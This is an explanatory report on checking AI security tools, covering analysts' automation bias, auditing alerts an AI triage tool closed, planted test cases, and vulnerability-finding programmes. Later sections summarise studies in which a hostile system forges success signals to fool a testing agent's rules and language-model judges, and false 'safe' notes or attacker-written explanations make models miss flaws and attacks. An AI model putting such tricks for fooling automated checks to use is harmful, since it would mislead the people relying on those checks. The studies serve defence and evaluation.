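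The cadets had more training in AI and military decisions than the public, but they also did better in the practice rounds. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so wider experience with AI may explain some of the gap. Kahn and colleagues treat training as a plausible but unproven explanation.

A review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation bias errors with a tool that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In a SOC, a more accurate tool can therefore produce fewer errors in total while each remaining error becomes harder to catch.

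### Dismissing a correct alarm

Analysts can also wrongly reject a tool's warning. In the phishing trial, aware analysts dismissed 12% of the agent's correct malicious verdicts. In the example of 1,000 emails, this lets through about 12 of the 96 attacks that the agent flagged. Roughly as many get through when analysts review the other 880 emails with the verdicts visible.

A case from March 2023 shows how dismissing a security tool's alerts can seem reasonable. Attackers had hidden malicious code in the desktop app of 3CX, an internet phone software maker that claimed 600,000 business customers. IT Supply Chain's *SmoothOperator* reports that on 22 March the security company SentinelOne began to see a spike in detections of suspicious behaviour by the app. Customers asked about the alerts on 3CX's forum the same day, and some took them for false positives, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew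 Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* (2023). Goodin (2023) reported in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* that 3CX's support team knew about the detections but took no action for a week.

3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, denied that the company had ignored the alerts. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes his explanation to The Register. The company had checked the app on VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products, and found nothing, so it considered SentinelOne's alert a false positive. He said false positives were not unusual for internet phone apps. A second check a few days later gave the same result. The company understood the extent of the breach only when another security firm, CrowdStrike, provided the details.

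Frequent false positives are a fair reason to doubt an alarm, but a VirusTotal scan was the wrong way to check this one. SentinelOne had detected suspicious behaviour, and a clean scan mainly shows that other products don't yet flag the file as malicious. Repeating the scan added little because it could fail for the same reason. Examining which outside addresses the app contacted, and why, would have tested the alarm directly.

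The software's makers, not SOC analysts, dismissed the alarm, so the case can't show how often analysts make this mistake. It does suggest that, before rejecting a "malicious" verdict, analysts should record a harmless explanation for the specific behaviour that raised the alarm. For FIN-23, the laptop in the earlier example, "the destination has a clean reputation" would not be enough because it doesn't explain why 3.1 GB left the laptop at night.

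Warnings about automation bias might make the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, more common. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, so the cadets resisted wrong advice but were no more likely than the public to accept correct advice. The 45% figure is probably misleading, though, because it appears to include people who kept an answer that was already correct. The number of trials behind it matches the total number of easier tasks with AI advice.

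### What each review procedure costs

Four common proposals for keeping analysts from deferring to the tool are to have them decide before they see its verdict, hide the verdict altogether, add a second reviewer, and reduce the workload. None has strong supporting evidence from a SOC, and the first three take substantial time.

#### Deciding before seeing the verdict

An analyst who records a conclusion before seeing the tool's verdict has something to compare it with. The pathology experiment gives some support for this practice, because the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final answers almost as much as their own earlier estimate did. The pull of a number or suggestion on a person's judgement is called anchoring. Deciding first may prevent the tool's verdict from becoming the anchor, but an analyst could also become attached to a wrong first answer.

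The low error rates in the cadet study don't show that the procedure works. Every participant decided before receiving advice, so the study had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

Deciding before seeing the tool's verdict is slow if the analyst has to repeat the whole investigation, which Kohgadai's respondents estimated takes about 75 minutes. The tool can instead gather the records and show them without its verdict or rationale, which keeps most of the time saved on lookups. The analyst records a decision and the main reason for it, and the software then reveals the verdict. Like a case report, the screen should also list what the tool didn't search.

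If an analyst's first verdict differs from the tool's, the analyst should have to explain the final choice, whichever verdict they choose. Supervisors can also use the stored first verdicts to measure deference, by counting how often analysts abandon a correct verdict for the tool's wrong one.

#### Blind review

In a blind review, the analyst judges the case without ever seeing the tool's verdict. The closest available test is the control group in the phishing trial, which missed far fewer of the planted attacks but flagged 35% of the harmless emails.

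Hiding the verdict takes more than removing it from the screen. If a queue contains only cases the tool closed, the reviewer knows it judged all of them harmless. The team therefore has to mix in flagged cases and remove priority colours, rationales and any other clue to the verdict. In the phishing example, reviewing 100 closed emails together with 25 flagged ones would take roughly five hours at the longer review times. That is practical for a few high-value accounts, or for a sample of cases in an audit.

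#### A second reader

A second analyst helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each misses 17% of attacks independently, both miss the same attack only 3% of the time, or on average less than one of the 24 attacks in the example. But if each also flags 35% of harmless emails independently, together they will flag about 58%, or nearly 500 of the 856. They would also disagree on about 390 harmless emails, and somebody would have to settle each one.

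A second analyst helps less if both analysts see the agent's verdict. If each misses 46% of the 24 attacks independently, about five get past both. But they read the same persuasive rationale, so their mistakes probably won't be independent. If the second analyst misses 80% of the attacks the first missed, about nine get past both, only two fewer than with one analyst.

Several practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues already favoured such checks. In one SOC, experienced colleagues check the model's output by hand. Another interviewee proposed the "four-eyes principle", under which at least two people must approve a new response procedure before its release. Some suggested using a second model to check for the first one's mistakes. A second model costs less than an analyst, but if it is given the same incomplete records, it may repeat the error, as 3CX's second scan did.

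Having two analysts read all 880 emails without seeing the tool's verdicts would take about 70 hours. It makes more sense to reserve the second analyst for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as clearing an alert on the payment server, and to have that person examine the records before reading the first analyst's conclusion.

#### Lower workload

Giving SOC staff fewer cases could ease the time pressure and fatigue they blame, but extra time alone may not be enough. In the phishing trial, aware analysts spent 53% more time on malicious emails but weren't significantly better at recognising them. The trial didn't vary the workload, so it can't show how they would perform on a quieter shift.

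Lowering the workload requires more staff or fewer reviews. The agent can reduce the number of reviews by closing emails it classifies as harmless, as Microsoft's product does, but then no one reviews the attacks it misses.

Most practitioners in the 25 interviews preferred a tool that errs towards false positives and leaves the final check to people. The phishing trial offers some support, since aware analysts caught 88% of the attacks that the agent flagged but only 54% of those it called harmless. Suppose a lower threshold makes the agent flag another 80 emails, including 12 of the 24 attacks it would have missed. At the 88% rate, analysts would catch about 11 of those 12 in about three hours. Reviewing all 880 emails would take them 26 hours and catch only slightly more attacks.

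Lowering the threshold works only if the agent scores many of its missed attacks just below the current one, because it will still miss attacks it scores far lower. Analysts who see more false alarms could also start dismissing correct ones. The team can check the first point by looking up the scores of past missed attacks, and the second by tracking how often analysts reject correct malicious verdicts after the change.

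## Auditing the cases no analyst saw

A team can learn from the attacks its tool missed only after finding them, and most are among the alerts that the tool closed and no analyst opened. In an audit, people investigate some of those alerts from the start. But a month of closed alerts may contain only one attack for every few thousand harmless alerts, so a small audit will usually find no attacks, however good or bad the tool is.

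### Why missed attacks stay hidden

Once the tool closes an alert, the case leaves the queue and the tool counts it as harmless in its own statistics. A dashboard built on those statistics will show no false negatives even if there are hundreds.

AI security tools can dismiss many real attacks without an analyst seeing them. In the benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, five agent designs dismissed between 40% and 70% of the alerts that came from attacks. They were no more thorough before closing an alert than before escalating it, although closing ends the investigation. A sixth design, built to require stronger evidence before closing, missed only 3.1%, but a simpler method would have done slightly better. In the test, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity, so escalating everything from those two rules would have missed about 2%.

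Customer complaints and later incidents reveal some missed attacks, but mostly the obvious ones. A customer will call if files are encrypted, but not if an attacker quietly copies them. An incident investigation can trace an attack back to a closed alert only if somebody noticed the incident and the logs still exist. Drug regulators have the same problem with voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using such reports to work out how common a side effect is. Complaints are likewise useful for finding individual mistakes, but a month without complaints is weak evidence that there were no mistakes.

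An attack often sets off several alerts, so wrongly closing one doesn't always let the attack through. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) therefore counts an attack as lost only when no alert about it remains open. In the paper's simulation of a large company's systems, a language model removed 90% of the false positives it was given, but also lost 31–44% of the attacks. For each wrongly closed alert, an audit should record whether another alert from the same attack reached an analyst, and how much later.

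### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the tool closes 100,000 alerts in a month, and 50 of them come from separate real attacks. An auditor picks 300 closed alerts at random and investigates them. Each has a 99.95% chance of being harmless, so the chance that all 300 are harmless is 0.9995³⁰⁰, or about 86%. The audit will probably miss all 50 attacks.

To see what a clean sample does prove, let p be the share of closed alerts that are attacks and n the number reviewed. The chance of finding no attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that would produce such a sample only 5% of the time:

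(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, 300 clean reviews let the team say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of the closed alerts are attacks, which could still mean 1,000 attacks. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean reviews. The table assumes ten minutes per review.

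| Closed alerts reviewed | Chance of finding none of the 50 attacks | Most attacks compatible with a clean sample | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 86% | About 1,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 61% | About 300 | 167 |
| 3,000 | 22% | About 100 | 500 |
| 10,000 | Under 1% | About 30 | 1,667 |

Even 3,000 reviews may not be enough to show that the rate is below 0.1%. If the closures include 50 attacks, a sample of that size has a 78% chance of containing at least one. If it contains exactly one, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 0.16%.

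Lawyers ask a similar question when software selects documents for a lawsuit and nobody reads the rest. They call the share of unread documents that are relevant "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. In the SOC example, two percentage points is 2,000 alerts, so a sample large enough for a lawsuit may be far too small for a SOC.

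Elusion also differs from the false negative rate, the share of attacks that the tool missed. In the example, elusion is only 0.05%, but if the tool correctly flagged 150 other attacks that month, it missed 50 out of 200, or 25%. After 300 clean reviews, the number of missed attacks could be anywhere from zero to about 1,000, so the tool's recall could be from 13% to 100%. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that a small sample containing no relevant documents can give a misleading impression of perfect recall.

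In one version of Canale's system, fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model decided the rest. The model lost none of the 25 attacks among the alerts it decided, but by the exact formula, that result is compatible with a loss rate of up to 11%. When Canale ran the system on three new simulated companies, the model lost four attacks.

### Sampling where mistakes are likely

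Auditors who review a random sample spend most of their time on alerts that were very unlikely to be attacks. They can find more mistakes by concentrating on risky closures, such as those that involved valuable systems, scored just below the tool's threshold, or relied on searches that returned nothing.

Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 closures are high-risk and contain 30 of the 50 missed attacks. If auditors review 600 of these high-risk closures, the sample should contain about nine missed attacks. A random sample of 600 closures from the whole month would contain 0.3 on average.

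The team can't simply apply the high-risk group's error rate to every closure. It has to scale up each group separately and add the results. It also has to allow for attacks that the auditors looked at but didn't recognise. For each group,

estimated missed attacks = N × x ÷ (n × s)

N is the number of closures in the group, n is the number reviewed, x is the number of attacks found, and s is the share of attacks in the sample that auditors recognise. If s is 80%, the auditors will find about seven of the nine attacks. The table also includes a random sample of 400 from the other closures.

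| | High-risk closures | Other closures |
|---|---|---|
| Closed by the tool | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Missed attacks (unknown to the team) | 30 | 20 |
| Reviewed | 600 | 400 |
| Attacks found | 7 | 0 |
| Scaled up | About 23 | 0 |
| Corrected for auditors' misses | About 29 | 0 |
| Upper limit from the clean sample | Not applicable | About 920 |

The estimate for the high-risk group is close to the truth, though with only seven attacks found it could easily have been off by a third or more. The estimate of zero for the other closures is wrong, but the sample of 400 had only about an 8% chance of containing any of the 20 attacks. The upper limit of 920 comes from applying the rule of three to 320 effective reviews (400 × 0.8). The team should report the two groups separately, because a combined total of 29 would hide how uncertain the estimate for the larger group is.

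The 400 reviews of the low-risk group are worth doing even though the team will probably find nothing, because otherwise it would have no evidence about 98% of the closures. The team judges risk from past attacks, and a new kind of attack may have none of the usual warning signs. If the risk ranking uses the tool's own score, the low-risk group will also include any attack that the tool wrongly scores as harmless with high confidence.

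The random sample becomes more useful over time. After a year, the team will have reviewed 4,800 of the other closures. If it has still found no attacks, the upper limit falls from 920 a month to about 77. This works only if the tool and the attacks stay much the same, so the team has to start a new count after a major model update.

A single attack in the random sample would add 245 attacks to that month's estimate, or 306 after the correction for auditors' misses. Over many months the highs and lows average out, but a manager who sees only one month might think the tool had suddenly broken.

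### Re-reviewing a closed case

Auditors should judge cases without seeing the tool's verdict. In the phishing trial, the catch rate was 54% with the verdict visible and 83% without it. At those rates, if auditors find no misses in a sample of 300, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1.9% if they saw the verdict, or 1.2% if they didn't.

The auditor therefore starts from the original alert and the stored records, without seeing the tool's closing note. The audit queue mixes cases the tool closed with cases it flagged. The auditor may run new searches and should check what happened after the tool closed the alert. If the laptop contacted a known attacker's server two days later, the auditor has evidence that nobody had at the time.

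Auditors also raise false alarms, and scaling up from the sample multiplies them. If auditors mistake 1% of the 400 other closures for attacks, those four errors would add nearly 1,000 nonexistent attacks to the estimate, even before the correction. A second person should investigate each apparent miss before the team counts it. That person should also get some cases the first auditor called harmless, so that they can't infer the first verdict from being asked to review a case.

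Disagreements will often be about local circumstances. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a measurement from one SOC in which 49% of alerts correctly matched a suspicious pattern but had a legitimate business explanation. An auditor who doesn't know that explanation may see an attack. The two reviewers should first write down what evidence would settle the question, such as confirmation from the laptop's owner, then try to get it. If they still disagree, a senior analyst who hasn't seen either verdict can decide.

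Some cases will remain unresolved because logs have expired or the owner has left. Counting them all as harmless may make the tool look better than it is. The team can calculate the estimate twice, once with the unresolved cases as harmless and once with them as attacks. If the two results are far apart, the team needs to keep its records longer.

For each confirmed miss, the auditors should separately record whether the tool had enough evidence to recognise the attack. If the closure contradicted the available logs, the tool needs to be changed, but a better model won't help if the decisive log never reached the tool.

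### Searching old closures with new information

A case that looked harmless when it was closed may look suspicious once new information comes out. When another company publishes the addresses, file fingerprints or methods that an attacker used, the team can search its closed cases for them. This only works if the tool stores the identifiers from each case in a searchable form, because a search won't find them in a screenshot or a summary such as "routine backup".

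Once researchers had confirmed the 3CX attack, for example, a SOC could have found and reopened every closed alert that mentioned the company's app. It could also have looked for computers that ran the same version without raising an alert.

A match doesn't prove there was an attack. Attackers rent addresses that later go to innocent users, so the date of the connection matters. Attacks found this way are not a random selection, so the team should leave them out of the weighted estimate unless they were already in the audit sample. These attacks are urgent even so, because the attacker may still be in the network.

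#### Exclusions that nobody revisits

Judging alerts harmless can also prevent future ones. After enough false positives from a backup program, an analyst may add an exclusion to the detection rule so that it ignores the program. If an attack later matches that exclusion, an auditor will have no closed alert to sample.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Maintainers were no more likely to revisit an exclusion when its rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack technique.

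An old exclusion can still be correct, and the study covers a public collection, not the versions that SOCs edit for themselves. But for 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file path, a program without special privileges could match the exclusion just by using the right filename. A team can review broad exclusions of this kind first. It can also give each new exclusion an expiry date and keep a sample of the events the exclusion suppresses for auditors to check.

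### Testing with planted attacks

A seeded test is a case with a known answer that the team places in the queue. Seeded tests let the team measure performance directly, without waiting for enough real attacks to turn up in a sample.

The team can test the tool by recreating an attack on a dedicated computer, or by replaying the records of an old attack with new names and dates. It then checks whether the tool flags the alert. It can test the auditors by placing an attack among the closed cases awaiting review and checking whether they recognise it. The team needs to record the two results separately, because even an excellent auditor can't catch an attack in a case that never enters the sample.

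Suppose the tool catches 20 out of 20 planted attacks. The same reasoning as for a clean sample gives a lower limit on its detection rate:

detection rate = 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%

So 20 successes out of 20 support a detection rate of at least about 86%, not 100%. With one miss in the 20, that lower limit falls to about 78%. Supporting a rate of at least 95% takes 59 successes without a miss.

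The auditors' results on planted attacks give the value of s in the weighted estimate. If they recognise 16 of 20, s is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. In the example, the estimate for the high-risk group is 29 missed attacks, but the uncertainty in s alone means the number could be from 25 to 41.

These figures apply only to attacks like the ones planted. In Canale's simulation, the complete system kept 57–61% of attacks in its main tests, but detected only 17% of attacks of types held out from its tuning. A team that reuses the vendor's demonstration attacks may therefore get a much better result than it would against real attackers. It should write some new tests and include false explanations in fields that an attacker controls, since these explanations made the model in the simulation miss more attacks.

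During a test on live systems, someone may mistake the test for a real incident and shut down a server, so at least one person on duty must be able to identify it. The team should keep the list of tests where neither the tool nor the auditors can read it. The team also has to remove planted cases from its incident statistics and from any data used to train the tool.

#### Planted images in airport screening

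Airports have used a similar method, threat image projection, for years. It adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener has to find it and then learns whether the answer was right. This gives screeners practice with threats they almost never see, and gives supervisors each screener's detection rate. At many airports in the European Union, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

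The planted images don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images from one European airport, where screeners detected 88% of planted threats. After correcting for how they had selected the images, the researchers found that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that passed through the heel of a shoe. Unlikely scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, were also common. Overall, 34% of images had at least one of these problems, which were much more common when the system added a threat to loose items in a tray (65%) than to a bag (8%).

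The raters knew that every image contained a planted threat and had an hour's introduction to the possible flaws, so the 34% doesn't mean that screeners recognise a third of the tests at work. But an earlier study found they do recognise some. If so, the 88% partly measures how well they spot fakes, and they might learn to look for signs of a fake instead of signs of a weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the method still serves its purpose, since screeners rated two-thirds of the images as realistic.

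In a SOC, equivalent flaws include a computer called TEST-01, an employee who appears in no staff directory, and an attack recorded in one log but missing from the others. Planting a complete attack is harder than adding an image to an X-ray. The team can ask auditors afterwards which cases they thought were tests. If the auditors often guess correctly, the measured s is probably too high.

There is better evidence that planted cases measure auditors' performance than that they improve it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments with seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked, inserting short periods with frequent targets and feedback, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people check each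 image. Neither study involved security logs, but a team that wants to catch more attacks should not rely on planted cases alone.

### Automated closure at Sophos

The largest deployment with a published error rate is at Sophos, which monitors many customers' systems. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) reports that Sophos's system processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months and closed 61% of them, roughly 1.9 million, before an analyst saw them. The reported false negative rate was 1.36%.

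AACT is a classifier, not a language model. It learns from analysts' past decisions, using features such as how often similar alerts led to an investigation in the last day, week or month, both for the same customer and for all customers. AACT closes an alert if the predicted chance that an analyst would investigate it is below a threshold. A false negative is a closed alert that should have been investigated, and isn't necessarily a successful attack.

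To measure AACT's errors, Turcotte and colleagues sent analysts a sample of the alerts it would have closed. This is much better evidence than a count of complaints. It also gave them new training data based on analysts' decisions rather than the model's own.

The 1.36% is still hard to interpret. In the paper's test on a public dataset, the false negative rate is the share of malicious alerts that the system wrongly closed. If the live figure means the same thing, and about 13% of alerts deserve investigation, as in the researchers' own six-month dataset, AACT wrongly closed around 5,700 alerts. If it means the share of closed alerts that should have stayed open, the total is about 26,000. The paper says only that this comes to less than one wrong closure per customer per week, which could still mean about 50 a year for a single customer.

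The paper gives neither the sample size nor a confidence interval. The researchers selected an equal number of alerts from each category, which covers rare categories well. They don't say whether they weighted the results. Without weighting, a category with ten closures counts as much as one with 100,000.

A more serious problem is that the audit checks AACT's predictions against analysts' decisions, which are also what AACT learns to predict. If analysts routinely mistake a certain kind of attack for harmless activity, AACT will learn to close those alerts, and the analysts who check the sample will agree. The paper doesn't describe a deeper investigation or specify whether AACT's score was hidden from the analysts checking the sample. The true number of missed attacks could therefore be higher than either estimate.

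Turcotte and colleagues report that all but two of the security events behind the missed alerts also produced other alerts that AACT handled correctly. The two exceptions were discovered later, and both resulted from analysts' labelling mistakes. Two is a minimum, since the count excludes any event that nobody reported or sampled. They also say that customers report most mislabelled alerts, but they don't explain how anyone could know about the ones that go unreported.

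Sophos' *A needle in a stack of needles* describes a similar model that Labrèche presented at a conference in 2026. Over two weeks, the model closed 57,344 of 138,917 high and critical alerts. Sophos says it tracks false negatives but gives no rate. It considers a small number acceptable because an incident usually causes several alerts.

The talk's main example partly supports this. An employee's computer had password-stealing malware, but the alerts that named the malware scored low, probably because alerts of that type are often false. Analysts found the infection because two alerts about possible password theft scored high. Extra alerts give this protection only if the model doesn't score them all too low for the same reason, and an attacker whose every step resembles a common false alarm could go undetected.

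## Checking AI tools that look for vulnerabilities and test defences

Security teams also use AI to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Some tools read source code and report vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Testing agents try to break into an organisation's systems with its permission, which is called penetration testing.

This work is in one way easier to check than alert triage, because a reviewer can often reproduce a vulnerability by giving the same program the same input, while an alert concerns a past event. It is also riskier than only searching logs, because a testing agent can take an online shop offline.

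Nearly all alerts are harmless, whereas outside reviewers judged that more than 90% of the AI-reported vulnerabilities they examined for Anthropic were real. People reviewing vulnerability reports therefore spend less effort looking for the rare real case and more on deciding how serious each vulnerability is.

### From scope to disclosure

A reviewer should check a finding's scope first, then reproduce it, rate its severity, look for duplicates and disclose it to the software's maintainer.

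Scope covers whether the team had permission to test the system and whether the finding violates one of the software's guarantees. In May 2026, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, received a scan of their code by Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced the model a month earlier, and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that he and curl's other security maintainers spent several hours on the list and accepted one, at low severity. Of the other four, three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and one was an ordinary bug. Those three might still have been reproducible, since reproduction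 shows only that a program behaves as described.

To reproduce a finding, someone other than the agent should run the steps on an isolated copy of the software. This has become easier because AI-written reports now often include a working test. The reviewer should also check any proposed fix. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that one finding from a later Anthropic scan had the problem backwards, and that its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

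Severity depends on how much harm the flaw could do and whether anyone could trigger it in real use. Stenberg complains that many AI findings rely on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. The severity rating also determines where the report is filed. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked researchers to file low- and medium-severity reports in public, and keeps only high and critical ones private.

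A duplicate is a flaw that somebody has already reported or fixed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes checking for existing fixes after reproducing a flaw and assessing its severity, just before writing the report. That timing makes sense because somebody may fix the flaw while the finding waits. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found 18 vulnerabilities that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. A quick search when a finding arrives could also save the work of reproducing a known flaw, so a team might search twice.

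The team then sends the report privately, unless the maintainer prefers otherwise, and allows time for a fix before publishing. The usual limit is 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. A short human-written summary helps because AI-written reports often run to hundreds of lines.

### How often experts agreed with the model

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities in widely used software with Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) updates several measures of agreement from the project on a public dashboard. The table shows them alongside curl's results. The first row comes from Tom's Hardware, and the third from Garrity's analysis of Anthropic's public ledger of findings.

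| Who checked | Findings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contractors, early sample | 198 | About 90% got exactly the model's severity rating |
| Mostly outside security firms, May | 1,752 that the model rated high or critical | 90.6% valid; 62.4% still high or critical |
| Software maintainers, about five months into the project | Those with ratings from both the model and the maintainer | Model rated 91.5% high or critical; maintainers 51.3% |
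| Outside security firms, November | 6,376 of all severities | 94.2% valid |
| curl's maintainers, May | 5 | 1 vulnerability |
| curl's maintainers, November | 45 | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs |

The 94.2% and curl's 5 out of 45 measure different things. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the flaw is real, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer won't fix it because it falls outside the project's threat model. By a similar standard, 41 of curl's 45 findings (91%) were real problems. The model was good at finding flaws but much worse at judging which ones mattered.

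curl is also an unusually hard test. Other AI tools had already prompted 200–300 fixes there before the May scan, and by November the project had raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Even so, maintainers classed 80% of the November findings as "just a bug", compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports they had received earlier in the year.

The model's severity ratings became less reliable as the checks grew larger and more independent of Anthropic. In May, reviewers downgraded 493 of the 1,587 valid findings to below high severity. The maintainers' ratings may exaggerate the problem, because maintainers have rated only some of the findings, usually in a published advisory. Still, a team that schedules urgent repairs by the model's ratings would probably schedule far too many.

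The 94.2% may not hold for unreviewed findings. By 2 November the project had 37,966 candidates, and outside firms had examined only 17% of them. Anthropic prioritises those that seem most severe, so the reviewed findings aren't a random sample. Tom's Hardware made a similar objection to Anthropic's early claim of thousands of severe vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had extrapolated from the 198.

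Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticised Anthropic in June for withholding the details needed to judge its data. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding in the ledger, so outsiders can later verify that the details haven't changed, but a hash can't show that a finding was valid. Garrity, who works for the security vendor VulnCheck, counted 245 withdrawn findings in the ledger and only 202 fixed ones, while the dashboard reported 421 patches. The withdrawals made him doubt the rate of valid findings, but they are weak evidence because a finding can count as withdrawn if it duplicates a known issue or somebody edits its details, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The difference between the 202 fixed findings and the 421 patches is harder to explain.

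None of these figures measures what the model missed. The May scan found one vulnerability in curl, but the project's October release fixed 22. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, says one of them was significant enough to bring the release forward by a few weeks. Some of the 22 may have entered the code after May, but a short list of findings is still poor evidence that software is safe.

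### The work that findings create

By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers and knew of 629 (about 12%) that had been patched. It sent 3,225 of the reports without independent review, sometimes because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Skipping review gets findings to maintainers sooner but leaves them to do the checking. In May, Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to slow down, and that high- or critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average.

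Most reports to curl now describe something real, so somebody has to deal with them. Stenberg says invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026. The project had published 188 vulnerabilities in its history by May, and by November it had confirmed 81 in 2026 alone. Stenberg describes the main maintainers as strained and overloaded. When 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner arrived in one email, he spread them over several days to soften the impact on his colleagues. Eleven of the reported bugs were still open when he wrote about them.

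Organisations that scan their own code can match the pace of scanning to how quickly they can fix what they find. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. A team that scans other people's software should agree on a pace with the maintainers and send the most serious findings first.

### Can the tested system fake a finding?

A testing agent has to decide whether its attack worked. It can apply a fixed rule, such as looking for certain content in the target's reply, or ask a language model to judge the reply. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) examines whether an attacker who controls that reply could make a failed attack look successful. Fake successes waste the team's time and can delay its review of real findings.

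The researchers fooled nine of the 15 fixed rules in one testing system. All nine relied on something the attacker controlled. The other six relied on evidence out of the attacker's reach, such as a secret value the tester had generated or a separate check of what the server had stored. The researchers then read the source code of 16 more rules and predicted which ones they could fool. Under their original assumptions, 13 of the 16 predictions were correct. All 16 were correct after the researchers gave the attacker an extra ability partway through.

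Fixed rules were easier to fool than language models. The main rule failed once the attacker controlled 2% of the reply, compared with a median of 50% for eight models. Combining the two gave worse results.

| Method | Genuine findings confirmed | Fake successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 100% | 97% |
| Most easily fooled model | 97% | 29% |
| Most resistant model | 61% | 0% |
| Majority vote of six models | 55% | 6% |
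| Fixed rule, then the six models | 100% | 99% |
| Stricter rule | 18% | 0% |

The combination did badly because it accepted a finding if either part did. Requiring both parts to accept it would have rejected the fake findings but confirmed none of the genuine ones. The stricter rule accepts a finding if it is backed by evidence that the attacker can't write, and otherwise requires more than one signal. Few genuine findings in the data met that standard.

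Fujiyama and Shamim recommend a third verdict, "escalate", for findings that the stricter rule can't settle. With this verdict added, the system accepted no fakes and missed no genuine findings. They say escalation takes analysts' time only during an attack, which seems too optimistic. If the stricter rule confirms 18% of 39 genuine findings, people have to settle the other 32.

The fixed rule's perfect score in the first column means little, because the system's own rules determined which findings counted as genuine. One application supplied 84% of the evidence, and the models in the table were small enough to run on a single graphics card. Larger commercial models may be harder to fool. The study included no analysts, so it can't show how people would respond to a fake "confirmed" label. The protection fails if the system under test is hostile, because that system receives the tester's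 secret values.

### Models that trust a false "safe"

An AI reviewer can also receive wrong information from another tool. Static analysis tools examine code without running it and report possible flaws, or note that a safety check is in place. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how language models use such notes. They asked models whether each function in 916 pairs was vulnerable, where each pair contained a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Some notes were true, while others falsely stated that a missing check was present or that an existing check was missing. A model could detect either kind of false note by reading the function.

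True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points in the two setups tested. False reassurance did much more harm than false alarms. In the main comparison, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model detected 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes, but 64% with false reassurance about the same operations. The largest drop for any model was 19 points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

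The models' written answers point to the same explanation. The model deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but may have disputed as few as 28% of the false reassurances. When the researchers asked it in a separate step to check each claim, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false reassurances. It could usually identify a false reassurance when asked to check, but often didn't check otherwise. Similarly, analysts in the phishing trial who saw the agent's verdicts accepted wrong "harmless" ones far too often.

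Telling the model to be careful did not reliably fix the problem. One reworded prompt improved detection under false reassurance by 18 percentage points on the functions used to choose it, but on new functions the gain was about eight points and not statistically significant. Checking each claim separately, then showing the model which claims had failed, worked better. On unseen functions, this raised detection from 54% to 66% for deepseek-chat and from 78% to 84% for Alibaba's qwen-plus, though the qwen-plus gain could have been chance.

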